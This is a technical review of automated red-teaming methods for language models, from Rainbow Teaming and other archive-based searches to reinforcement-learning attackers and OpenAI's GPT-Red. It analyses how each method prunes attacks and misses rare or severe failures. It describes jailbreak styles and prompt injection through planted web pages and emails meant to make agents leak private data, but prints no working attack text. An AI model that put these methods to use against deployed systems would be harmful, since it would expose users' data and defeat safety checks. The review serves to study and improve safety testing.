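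### How MAP-Elites works

The algorithm needs a fitness function f(x), which scores the quality of a solution x, and a descriptor d(x), which gives the cell that x belongs to. It fills some cells with random solutions, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a solution at random from the archive.
2. Make an altered copy, x′.
3. Calculate f(x′) and d(x′).
4. Store x′ in cell d(x′) if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score. Otherwise, discard x′.

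Suppose one cell in a MAP-Elites archive holds a solution that scores 0.9 and another holds one that scores 0.2. A new solution that scores 0.3 would be rejected if it belonged in the first cell. If it belonged in the second, it would replace the existing solution, and later rounds could improve it. Novelty search would not use the scores. MAP-Elites deletes the old solution whenever a better one arrives in the same cell, whereas AFL keeps earlier inputs when it saves a new one.

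### Rainbow Teaming and its two losses

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud and terrorism, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. The main targets were small open models that are now old.

Each cycle starts with a random attack from the archive (the parent) and a destination cell. An attacker model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. A filter then discards the new attack if its wording is too close to the parent's (a BLEU threshold of 0.6). If the attack passes, the target answers it. A judge model compares this answer with the stored answer to the attack already in the cell, and the attack that drew the more harmful answer is stored in the cell. The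 judge compares the answers four times, covering both orders, and the majority decides.

The search discards variants at two points. First, the filter removes about 24% of the rewritten attacks before they reach the target, which saves five of the seven model calls in a full cycle (one to the target and four to the judge). Then, when two attacks compete for a cell, the search discards the less harmful one, even if it also drew an unsafe answer. With batches of 16, a run of 2,000 steps produces about 32,000 candidates. Roughly 24,000 of them reach the target, and 100 remain at the end.

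Attacks that share a cell aren't always near-duplicates. One role-play attack might get the target to write an appeal for a fake charity, and another might get it to help with a false insurance claim. Both belong in the same cell, so the archive keeps only one. This loss is easier to repair, because the target has already answered both attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest taking extra attacks from copies of the archive saved earlier in the run, which they say could make the final set about ten times larger.

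The system also favours destination cells whose current attack has a low score F, the probability of an unsafe answer according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The weight of a cell is e^(−F/t), with t set to 0.1. (The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, but the description makes clear that it is intended.) A cell that scores 0.1 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores 0.9. As long as some cells lack a working attack, the system makes almost no attempt to find a second failure in the others.

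Letting the judge pick the more harmful answer should help find severe failures, because a cell can keep improving after its first success. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with Llama Guard's score, but the scores soon reached their maximum and the archive almost stopped changing. Llama Guard rated the resulting attacks as more successful than the usual ones, while GPT-4 rated them as less successful, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's errors. The researchers measured only whether attacks succeeded, not whether their usual judge led to more severe failures.

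The comparison also disadvantages rare failures, because it uses only one sampled answer per attack. A new attack that elicits an unsafe answer 5% of the time will succeed in only one of 20 such tests on average. If it does succeed, the archive stores that answer, and the attack can then stay in its cell even when compared with one that works 90% of the time but produced a slightly milder answer.

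### What a 92% success rate leaves out

After 2,000 steps, GPT-4 judged 92% of the archived attacks successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Because the archive keeps one attack per cell, these rates measure the share of cells in which the search found a failure, not how many failures each cell contains.

A retraining experiment suggests how much an archive can miss. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, then trained the model to refuse the 1,200 attacks from 12 of the archives. The success rate of the 300 attacks in the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%. A tester who relied on the 300 stored attacks would have thought the model almost completely safe. Some of the new attacks may not have worked before the retraining, so the 39%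 doesn't directly measure what the first 15 searches missed.

The best attack on one model may also work poorly on another. With four responses per attack, attacks found against Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral, while attacks found against Mistral succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 2. An archive built against a weak model could have discarded variants that a stronger model would fail on.

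Samvelyan and colleagues came closest to counting distinct failures in a test on 100 specific harmful requests. They compared 1,000 attacks from Rainbow Teaming with 2,000 from PAIR, which rewrites a prompt for one request at a time, and used the same attacker model for both. Llama Guard counted 66 successes on 41 requests for Rainbow Teaming and 14 successes on 11 requests for PAIR. A second classifier counted only eight successes on seven requests for Rainbow Teaming and one success for PAIR. The totals differ widely between the two classifiers, but Rainbow Teaming's more varied search reached more requests with half as many attacks under both.

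### Earlier attacks as starting points

An attack that loses its cell can no longer be a parent for new attacks. Two comparisons on Llama 2-chat 7B indicate why this matters. One version of the system ignored the archive and wrote every attack from scratch, while another used the archive but rewrote each attack only within its own cell. Both had lower success rates than the full system, although Samvelyan and colleagues published these results only as curves.

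There are figures for a similar comparison using trivia questions. The system looked for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong and a larger model gets right, and sorted them by topic, question word and length.

| Version | Cells filled | Average score | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses earlier questions | 97% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Writes from scratch | 90% | 0.79 | 0.60 |

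The version that wrote questions from scratch left gaps mainly among the short ones. The full system stored unsuccessful questions in empty cells, with a score of 0.1, so it could develop them later.

These results support the idea that an attack in one category can lead to a working attack in another. They also mean overwriting an attack can hurt the search in cells far from its own, much as input shadowing in fuzzing removes a step towards a later crash. But every version stored at most one attack per cell, so the comparisons don't show how much the overwritten attacks would have contributed.

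### Rainbow Teaming without its similarity filter

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search without the BLEU filter, three times for each setting. The compression ratio in the table is how many times smaller a standard compression program makes the archive's text. Repetitive text gives a higher ratio.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
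| Off | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

The filter appeared to hide failures in about seven of the 100 cells, but these may not be failures of the kinds the cells represent. The system assigns an attack to a cell based on the instructions it gave the attacker model, without checking whether the model followed them. GPT-4 judged only whether each answer was unsafe, not whether it matched the cell's risk category. An attack about fraud that the attacker copied almost unchanged into the terrorism cell would therefore count as a success there.

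The researchers report that without the filter, the search reused effective attacks across many cells. They used Llama Guard elsewhere to check that an answer violated the right category, but gave only GPT-4's figures for this comparison. The result therefore confirms that the filter greatly increases variety, but doesn't establish how many failures it hides. They acknowledge that the repetition has some value, since an attack that works almost unchanged in many cells reveals a weakness that doesn't depend on the category.

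The filter also conflicts with one of the reasons for using MAP-Elites. Samvelyan and colleagues expect an attack that works for one risk to work for another after small changes, but the filter removes the attacks with the smallest changes, such as a long template with a new request. The filter also compares each attack only with its parent, so two nearly identical attacks can both enter the archive if they have different parents.

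### RainbowPlus keeps every attack above a threshold

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes the limit of one attack per cell, so attacks no longer overwrite one another. At each step, the system writes 20 candidates for a cell, applies a BLEU filter with the same threshold of 0.6, and sends the remaining candidates to the target. A judge model gives each answer a probability of being unsafe, and the system stores every attack whose answer scores above 0.6. The filter can still remove variants before they reach the target.

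Against Ministral-8B, the system's archive held an average of 10,418 attacks after 1,000 steps, more than half of the 20,000 candidates it could have written. The archive from the researchers' version of Rainbow Teaming held 100. The reported diversity, calculated as 1 minus Self-BLEU, was 0.84 for both methods.

Dang and colleagues measured diversity on a selection with one attack per cell, because comparing all 10,418 RainbowPlus attacks with one another would have taken too much computation. The other 10,300 or so could all be slight rewordings of the selected ones, so the equal scores don't show that RainbowPlus found 100 times as many attacks without becoming repetitive.

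The table gives success rates against Ministral-8B, averaged over the six collections of harmful requests that the researchers used as starting points.

| Archive | Number of attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, as rerun by Dang and colleagues | 100 | 59% |
| RainbowPlus, all attacks | 10,418 | 88% |
| RainbowPlus, median attack in each cell | At most 100 | 92% |
| RainbowPlus, highest-scoring attack in each cell | At most 100 | 96% |

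The full archive has a lower success rate than an archive that keeps only the best attack from each cell, but it contains about 9,200 successful attacks, compared with at most 96. Judging by success rate alone would favor the smaller archive, even though it discards about 99% of the successes.

The researchers evidently selected the attacks in the last two rows from the full archive, since a cell needs several attacks to have a meaningful median. The search that produced them still had thousands of attacks to use as parents, so these rows don't test a search that keeps one attack per cell.

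Comparing RainbowPlus with the rerun of Rainbow Teaming doesn't isolate the effect of the archive either, because the methods differed in other ways. Dang and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming as writing one candidate per step, so it may have had only a twentieth as many chances as RainbowPlus. To save memory, they also had each target model judge its own responses in the Rainbow Teaming runs, while RainbowPlus used a separate safety classifier. Both methods used a much smaller attacker model than the original Rainbow Teaming. These changes may explain why the rerun reached only 3% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B, whereas the original reached at least 90% on all its main targets.

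Dang and colleagues argue that the larger archive and the new scoring have to work together. If a system used pairwise comparisons and admitted an attack only when it beat every attack already in the cell, adding M attacks to each of N cells would take

N × (1 + 2 + … + M) = N × M(M + 1)/2

comparisons. Scoring each attack separately takes only N × M judgements. For 100 cells and 100 new attacks in each, that is 505,000 comparisons against 10,000 scores.

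This explains why a large archive needs separate scores, but a small archive can use them too. A system could score every attack and keep only the highest in each cell, as Samvelyan and colleagues did when they replaced their judge with Llama Guard. Running that version with RainbowPlus's attacker, judge and number of queries would isolate the effect of the extra storage. Researchers could then count how many different harmful requests each archive exposes, using the same number of responses to each attack.

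### Raising the bar loses successful attacks

The RainbowPlus experiments varied the number of candidates per step and the score needed to enter the archive, but kept the similarity threshold at 0.6, so they don't show what the BLEU filter removes.

The results for the entry score are still informative. The target was Llama 2 7B Chat, and each run lasted 50 steps with ten candidates per step. The last column is the number of attacks times the success rate.

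| Score needed to enter | Attacks kept | Attack success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66% | 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81% | 129 |
| 0.6 | 133 | 89% | 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 94% | 96 |

Raising the minimum score for entry increased the archive's success rate but left it with fewer successful attacks, about 31% fewer with a minimum of 0.8 than with 0.2. This rule prunes by score, not by similarity. The figures come from separate runs, and the successful attacks may include many near-duplicates, but the figures show that the first judge gave low scores to some attacks that a larger judge later counted as successful.

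Another test counted each harmful request only once, however many attacks worked on it. On 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, RainbowPlus exposed failures on an average of 81.1% across 12 target models. The strongest rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, averaged 77.2%. On GPT-4.1 Nano, where RainbowPlus had its lowest success rate, it exposed failures on 6.0% of requests, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Dang and colleagues suggest that RainbowPlus needs a warm-up phase to do well on resistant models. This is a concern for rare failures because an archive that stores every success helps little until the search has found some. The test did not rate how severe the answers were.

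### Several attacks per cell, with a limit

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. Each cell can hold many attacks, up to a limit. When a cell is full, a new attack replaces the one with the lowest toxicity score if the new one scores higher. The archive supplies examples for training four attacker models, each of which specialises in some of the styles.

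Their system sorts attacks more carefully than Rainbow Teaming does. One classifier identifies the risk from the target's answer, and another model identifies the style from the attack. An attack about fraud therefore can't count as one about terrorism just because the attacker was told to write about terrorism.

The researchers compared their archive with a single shared store. Earlier systems with such a store rejected new attacks that were too close to existing ones in wording or meaning. On three small targets, dividing the store into cells raised the number of cells filled and the total toxicity score. This suggests limits per category can preserve variety better than a similarity filter. But the researchers measured variety with the same kind of grid that organises the archive, which favours their design.

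They compared the full system with GFlowNets, an earlier method of training varied attackers, on three larger targets. For this comparison they summed the toxicity scores over the filled cells. The last column shows that total divided by the number of filled cells.

| Target | Method | Cells filled | Total score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GFlowNets | 81% | 89.0 | 0.71 |
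| Llama-3.1-8B | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 97% | 101.3 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GFlowNets | 75% | 73.4 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 99% | 95.2 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GFlowNets | 79% | 97.3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 97% | 129.6 | 0.87 |

On the first two targets, the higher total came entirely from filling more cells, because the average score in a filled cell fell slightly. A filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a working attack. For example, the original benchmark prompts filled 12% of the cells for Gemma-2-9B, with an average score of only about 0.12.

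None of these figures measures severity. The toxicity score is the probability that a classifier calls the answer unsafe, so a mild but obvious violation can score as high as a disastrous one. Wang and colleagues left out the highest score in each archive because a single successful attack brings it close to 1. They also didn't report how often each attack works, so their results don't separate rare failures from common ones.

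### When every attack gets the same score

Coarse scores create another problem for archives that keep one attack per cell. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) sorts attacks by six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of length, giving 216 cells. The judge looks for refusal phrases and gives 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer, and 0.8 or 1.0 for compliance. A new attack replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher, so the earlier attack stays if they tie.

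No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.4, so the first attack to draw an ambiguous answer in a cell stayed there for the rest of the run, even if a later one drew a more revealing answer. Mitra notes that such uniform scores give the search no direction for improvement. Keeping tied attacks, or using a judge that can distinguish between ambiguous answers, would preserve some of the partial signals in those answers.

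The grid revealed differences between targets that a single success rate per model would have hidden. The best attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 0.8, but one strategy that worked on Gemini consistently failed on GPT-4o-mini.

The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells and stopped reaching new ones after about 20 rounds. Mitra takes this plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough. It could also mean that some cells are almost impossible to fill, for example because a given strategy and encoding nearly always produce prompts of similar length. An empty cell is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe there.

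The study provides little evidence about rare or severe failures. Each run had 30 attacks per round for 30 rounds (20 for one of the four targets), or at most about 900 queries, all with a generic placeholder in place of real harmful requests. A manual check of 50 answers found that the judge had misclassified about 12%, mostly by scoring ambiguous answers as refusals, which removes attacks that might be close to working.

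### Letting the groups form during the search

Speciation does without a fixed grid and groups attacks as they appear. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, measured the distance between two attacks as

0.7 × (1 − c)/2 + 0.3 × r,

where c is the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings and r, from 0 to 1, is the difference between the target's answers on eight scores such as toxicity. An attack joins a group, or species, if it is within 0.25 of the group's most toxic attack. Attacks that fit no group go into a reserve with 500 places, where they may form a new one.

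These settings make the groups very broad. Two attacks that draw answers with identical scores can share a group even if their cosine similarity is as low as 0.29. The answers have much less influence on the grouping. Two attacks with identical embeddings would stay together unless r exceeded 0.83, which would require large differences on nearly all eight scores, so a group can contain attacks that draw quite different answers.

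Each group keeps its 25 most toxic attacks, so an attack can survive without being the best of its kind. Two groups merge if their leading attacks are within 0.25 of each other. A group that makes no progress for seven rounds remains in the archive but stops supplying parents. This saves queries, but it could end the search there just before a rare success.

Shelar and Desell compared this system to the same search without groups, using Llama 3.1-8B as both attacker and target. They ran each version five times, with 50 rounds per run.

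| Toxicity of the target's answers | Without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Median of the ten highest | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Highest | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The benefit of the groups appeared only in the most extreme answers, so a tester who looked only at the 95th percentile would have missed it. Of the five systems in this section, only this one has an evaluation that reports the extreme end of the harm scores separately. The result suggests that limiting competition between different kinds of attack can help a search find rare, more harmful answers.

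The evidence is preliminary. The highest value comes from the best of five runs, and one lucky run could also have supplied most of the top ten. The text also lists a maximum of 1.0, which conflicts with the 0.73 reported elsewhere. The two versions ran for the same number of rounds but may not have made the same number of queries. Toxicity scores mainly detect offensive language, so a polite, accurate answer to a dangerous request could score close to zero.

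Shelar and Desell list a comparison with a MAP-Elites archive as future work. Their result supports dividing attacks into groups, but until someone runs that comparison, it remains unclear whether each group should keep 25 attacks or one.

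## Rewarding novelty when the attacker is trained

Pruning an archive only removes attacks that the attacker has already written, whereas penalizing repetition during reinforcement learning changes which attacks it writes.

In this kind of training, the judge's score for each answer becomes the attacker's reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker so that prompts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely. If the reward measures only success, the attacker's average reward is

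π(x₁)R(x₁) + π(x₂)R(x₂) + …,

where π(x) is the chance that the attacker writes prompt x, and R(x) is the average reward for x. No mixture of prompts can beat the single best one, so an ideal attacker writes that prompt every time. If one attack works 90% of the time and a thousand others work 89% of the time, it never writes any of the thousand. Real training stops short of this ideal but moves towards it, because an attack that succeeds early becomes more likely, gets more tries and earns more reinforcement. The result is mode collapse.

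Most systems also penalise the attacker for moving too far from the language model it started as. This keeps its text fluent and should preserve some variety. With this penalty, the best possible attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × e^(R(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the starting model's chance of writing x, and β is the weight of the penalty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, set β to 0.001. At that value, a lead of just 0.01 in reward multiplies a prompt's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When they raised β, the attacks became more varied but fewer of them worked.

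### Repeated attacks earn less

The usual remedy is to reward novelty directly:

reward = success + λ × novelty.

Novelty is high when an attack differs from earlier ones, and λ sets how much novelty adds to the reward. This is a graded form of pruning, because the target still answers a repeated attack but the attacker gets a smaller reward for it. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes an all-or-nothing version, which gives no reward for any prompt the attacker has already discovered.

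The choice of λ creates a problem for rare failures. Suppose a near-duplicate has a novelty of 0.05 and a fresh attack 0.8. The table compares their average rewards in two situations.

| Situation | Near-duplicate | Fresh attack | Equal when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known trick works 90% of the time, and fresh attacks work 30% of the time | 0.90 + 0.05λ | 0.30 + 0.80λ | 0.80 |
| One variant in 50 works in a known family, and fresh attacks never work | 0.02 + 0.05λ | 0.80λ | 0.027 |

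The penalty weight λ must be above 0.8 to stop the attacker repeating the reliable trick, but below 0.027 to keep it searching the family with one working variant. No fixed weight does both, so a penalty strong enough to prevent mode collapse also drives the attacker away from a family that still contains a rare failure.

A judge could offset this by giving severe failures a larger reward. But with λ at 0.8, the working variant would need at least 30 times the reward of an ordinary success, and many judges output a probability, which can't exceed 1.

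A high λ also lets the attacker earn a good reward from new attacks even if they all fail. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that, in practice, automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work.

### Two designs from 2024

Curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong et al.) compares each new attack with every earlier attack in training. One novelty term measures shared wording, and another measures similarity in meaning, using the cosine similarity of embeddings. A third term, the entropy bonus, rewards randomness in the attacker's choice of words.

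The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small even at the time. Trained with the novelty terms, it found more attacks that worked against two instruction-following models than an attacker trained on success alone, and its attacks were more varied. Randomness by itself helped much less. The entropy bonus slightly increased the variety of meaning but not of wording, and raising the attacker's temperature didn't match the novelty terms either.

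Hong and colleagues also tested an earlier reward for drawing varied responses from the target. The attacker trained with this reward tended to keep writing similar prompts, because one prompt can draw many different responses.

The search found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from Llama 2-chat 7B, which had produced none in its developer's own tests. But the classifier's standard for toxicity was loose. In one published example, the attacker asked a harmless question about college football, the target replied that the sport isn't real, and the classifier rated that answer 51% likely to be toxic. The count is therefore weak evidence about severe failures.

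*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method. A language model first generates a large set of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then makes five successive attempts at a goal, and each later attempt gets a higher reward the more it differs from the most similar earlier one.

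All five attempts have the same goal, so their embeddings would be similar even if their tactics differed. The researchers therefore subtract the part of each embedding that the goals account for and compare what remains, which they call the style. They also penalise long attacks, because the attacker had learned to raise its novelty score by adding arbitrary text.

They multiply the parts of the reward instead of adding them. In the example above, repeating the reliable trick would earn 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and a fresh attack would earn 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, so the attacker switches to fresh attacks. In the family with one working variant, a near-duplicate would earn 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and a fresh attack that never works would earn nothing, so the attacker stays in the family. In principle, multiplication handles both situations. But a reward of 0.001 provides very little training signal,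 and Beutel and colleagues warn that rewards close to zero hurt training. The attacker would also leave the family if fresh attacks worked just 0.2% of the time.

The penalty covers only the current sequence, so a tactic regains its full value when the next goal begins. The pruning is therefore much less permanent than it would be if the penalty covered the whole history.

The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs for each trained attacker. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged the answer.

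| Attacker | Attack success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, no novelty term | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Multi-step, overall novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step, style novelty | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Varying the goals alone increased diversity more than the curiosity method did. Also rewarding novelty increased diversity further but modestly lowered the success rate. The curiosity method was also unstable, with an error margin of 42 percentage points on its success rate, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers even though they measured as diverse.

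Under a stricter measure, which counts an attack only if it achieves its assigned goal, the attacker with generated goals succeeded 15% of the time and the multi-step attackers succeeded 3% of the time. The multi-step attackers had largely ignored their goals and written whatever the general classifier would flag. Their attacks were more varied, but a tester looking for one specific severe failure would have done better without the novelty reward.

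### DiveR-CT and the nearest 16 attacks

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identify a flaw in measuring novelty as the average distance from all previous attacks. Each new attack has less effect on this average as the history grows. They prove that after t attacks, repeating the latest one lowers its novelty by at most about 2/(t + 1). An attacker that finds one unusual prompt can therefore repeat it almost without penalty.

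To fix this, they average the distance to only the 16 nearest earlier attacks, much as novelty search does for robots. Suppose the history holds 10,000 attacks, and a new one is 0.8 away from each of them. The table shows its novelty as the attacker keeps repeating it.

| Identical attacks already in the history | Average over the whole history | Average over the nearest 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
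| 1 | 0.800 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.799 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.799 | 0 |

If the attack is compared with the whole history, the attacker would have to repeat it 10,000 times to halve its novelty. The curiosity method's term for shared wording doesn't have this flaw, because it compares the attack with its closest matches.

DiveR-CT also lets the tester set a target for the average unsafe score. Training raises the weight on success when the attacks fall short of the target and lowers it when they exceed it. Zhao and colleagues argue that there is little reason to prefer an answer that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, because these scores often reflect the classifier's confidence rather than how harmful the answer is. If the judge did measure severity, though, a modest target would weaken the incentive to find the worst failures.

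They ran each version three times against a small GPT-2 model, with 512,000 queries per run. They also lowered the weight on success in the curiosity method to compare methods at similar success rates. The table reports diversity among successful attacks only. Here, a higher Vendi score means that a set contains more attacks that are effectively distinct in meaning.

| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score |
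|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, success weight 1.0 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

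DiveR-CT was more diverse by every measure at each level of success, but the nearest-neighbour rule explains only part of this. With a target of 0.7, the Vendi score was 0.123 for the full method, 0.117 for a version that used the whole history, and 0.084 for the curiosity method. Most of the gain therefore came from the other changes, and differences between runs could explain the rest. The rule had a clearer effect when the researchers added it to the curiosity method, where the Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at roughly similar success rates.

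The remedy makes pruning stricter. Once the history holds 16 close variants from a family, any further variant earns almost no novelty reward. If only one of 50 variants works, there is a 68% chance that it isn't among the first 16. The old average would have let the attacker keep trying variants with almost no loss of reward, though only by accident.

The changing weight on success may undo some of this. Success rates rose and fell in waves during training, and Zhao and colleagues believe these waves acted as small resets that sent the attacker to new topics. Restarting a fuzzer has a similar benefit.

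The choice of judge also affected which failures the search could find. When Zhao and colleagues switched from a toxicity classifier to Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT began to find cybersecurity attacks. The other two methods did not, even with the new judge.

### Changing the balance between success and novelty

Making novelty count for more, by lowering the weight on success from 1.0 to 0.3 with the novelty weights unchanged, cut the success rate by about half (see the curiosity rows in the table). The wording became more varied, but the average distance in meaning stayed at 0.36.

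Hong and colleagues varied the novelty weights in a simpler task, completing film reviews. A weight of 1.0 worked best for both novelty terms. Raising the entropy bonus's weight to 1.0, a hundred times its usual value, considerably reduced success. They acknowledge that testers must tune the weights and that the best values may depend on the model or task.

Zhao and colleagues found such a dependence. With its standard weights, the curiosity method did well against the small GPT-2 model, but its success rate fell sharply against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. When a target rarely fails, most of the attacker's reward comes from novelty. A novelty weight chosen on a weak model can therefore be far too high for a resistant one, whose remaining failures are likely to be rare.

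Neither team measured how many severe failures each setting found. Their experiments show that more weight on novelty can reduce attack success, but not whether the lost attacks included the most severe ones.

One way to avoid a single compromise between novelty and toxicity is to train in stages. In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) first train an attacker for novelty alone, then retrain it with a reward that combines toxicity and novelty. In the second stage, they sample several responses to each attack and score only the most toxic one, so an attack that works only occasionally is more likely to be rewarded. When they used the average score instead, the resulting attacks were less toxic.

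Human raters also scored 20 of the most harmful answers that each method found. The average rating was 0.85 for ToxiPrompt, 0.52 for the best rival and 0.33 for the curiosity method. ToxiPrompt's attacks were also the most varied, so variety and harm don't have to conflict. But the samples were small, the targets were small open models, and the methods differed in too many ways to attribute ToxiPrompt's results to the staging alone.

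In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) use GFlowNets, which train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack that scores 0.9 appears three times as often as one that scores 0.3, so the attacker keeps producing the weaker attack without a novelty bonus. Zhao and colleagues object that the method needs a starting collection of attacks and gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds of attack missing from it.

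### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is the main recent case. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. They describe no novelty term in the reward. Instead, they train the attacker against several targets, which they call defenders, and train the defenders at the same time. A typical round has five steps:

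1. The system picks a task for an AI agent, a defender to carry it out and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red edits something that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one web page or email that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks give a reward of 0 to any attack that breaks the rules.
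4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. The training algorithm updates both models.

In GPT-Red's training, a repeated attack earns less reward only when the defenders have learned to resist it. If they resist most of a family but one variant still works, that variant keeps its full reward, however closely it resembles the others. A penalty for similar text would reduce that reward, so it is more likely than GPT-Red's training to drive the attacker away from a family that still contains a working attack, provided the attacker has found that attack at least once.

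In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks (mode collapse), even though the defender kept changing. Training the attacker alone made mode collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did worse against defenders they hadn't trained on. Using many defenders produced more varied attacks, especially when each defender was highly resistant to a different kind of attack.

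Suppose there are three defenders. A general attack works half the time on each, and three specialised attacks each work 90% of the time on a different defender and never on the other two. An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart should always use the general attack, because each specialised attack averages only 30%. An attacker that can test drafts can identify the defender, choose the matching attack and succeed 90% of the time. But if the general attack worked 95% of the time on every defender, repeating it would still be the best strategy, so adding defenders encourages variety only if they have different weaknesses.

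Wallace and colleagues checked for this specialisation with an early version of GPT-Red, trained against nine frozen defenders. They ran the attacks it had found for each defender against the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had learned to find each defender's own weaknesses.

However, the test's result has other possible explanations. An attack on a weak defender may fail on a stronger one because the stronger one resists more attacks of every kind. An attack that works half the time would also often fail on a second try against the same defender. Even perfect specialisation could mean only nine distinct attacks, with one repeated against each defender. The test measures variety between defenders, but a search for rare failures also needs variety against a single target.

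The evidence for that kind of variety is qualitative. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attempts looked highly diverse on inspection, even within the same training environment, and publish examples. They don't give a diversity score or a count of distinct attack types that would allow a comparison with DiveR-CT.

### GPT-Red compared with people

To compare the models with human red-teamers, the researchers used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in planting instructions for AI agents. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by the models and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the people.

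Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The competition couldn't test for that because it supplied the scenarios and goals. It measured how often an attacker can find a working attack for a known goal, which is a different skill from noticing a failure that nobody has listed.

GPT-Red's training has a similar blind spot. The reward depends on the assigned goal and the final attack, and the system discards the attacker's earlier queries to the defender. If one of those queries caused an unexpected and more serious failure, the attacker would get no reward for it. Severity affects the reward mainly in tasks that try to elicit forbidden answers, where the judge scores how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red has had less training on those tasks than on tasks with planted instructions.

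Near-duplicates are useful to GPT-Red while it works on a goal. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising an attack after each of the defender's responses succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. This is consistent with the earlier budget example, in which searching one family helps when the target's replies give a useful signal.

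OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, show why testers need to keep searching after a developer has defended against the known attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, but GPT-Red could still write new ones that worked, though its success rate was below 4%. OpenAI also sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Across this test and others kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the remaining failures may be labelling errors, but training on weaker attacks evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to stronger ones.

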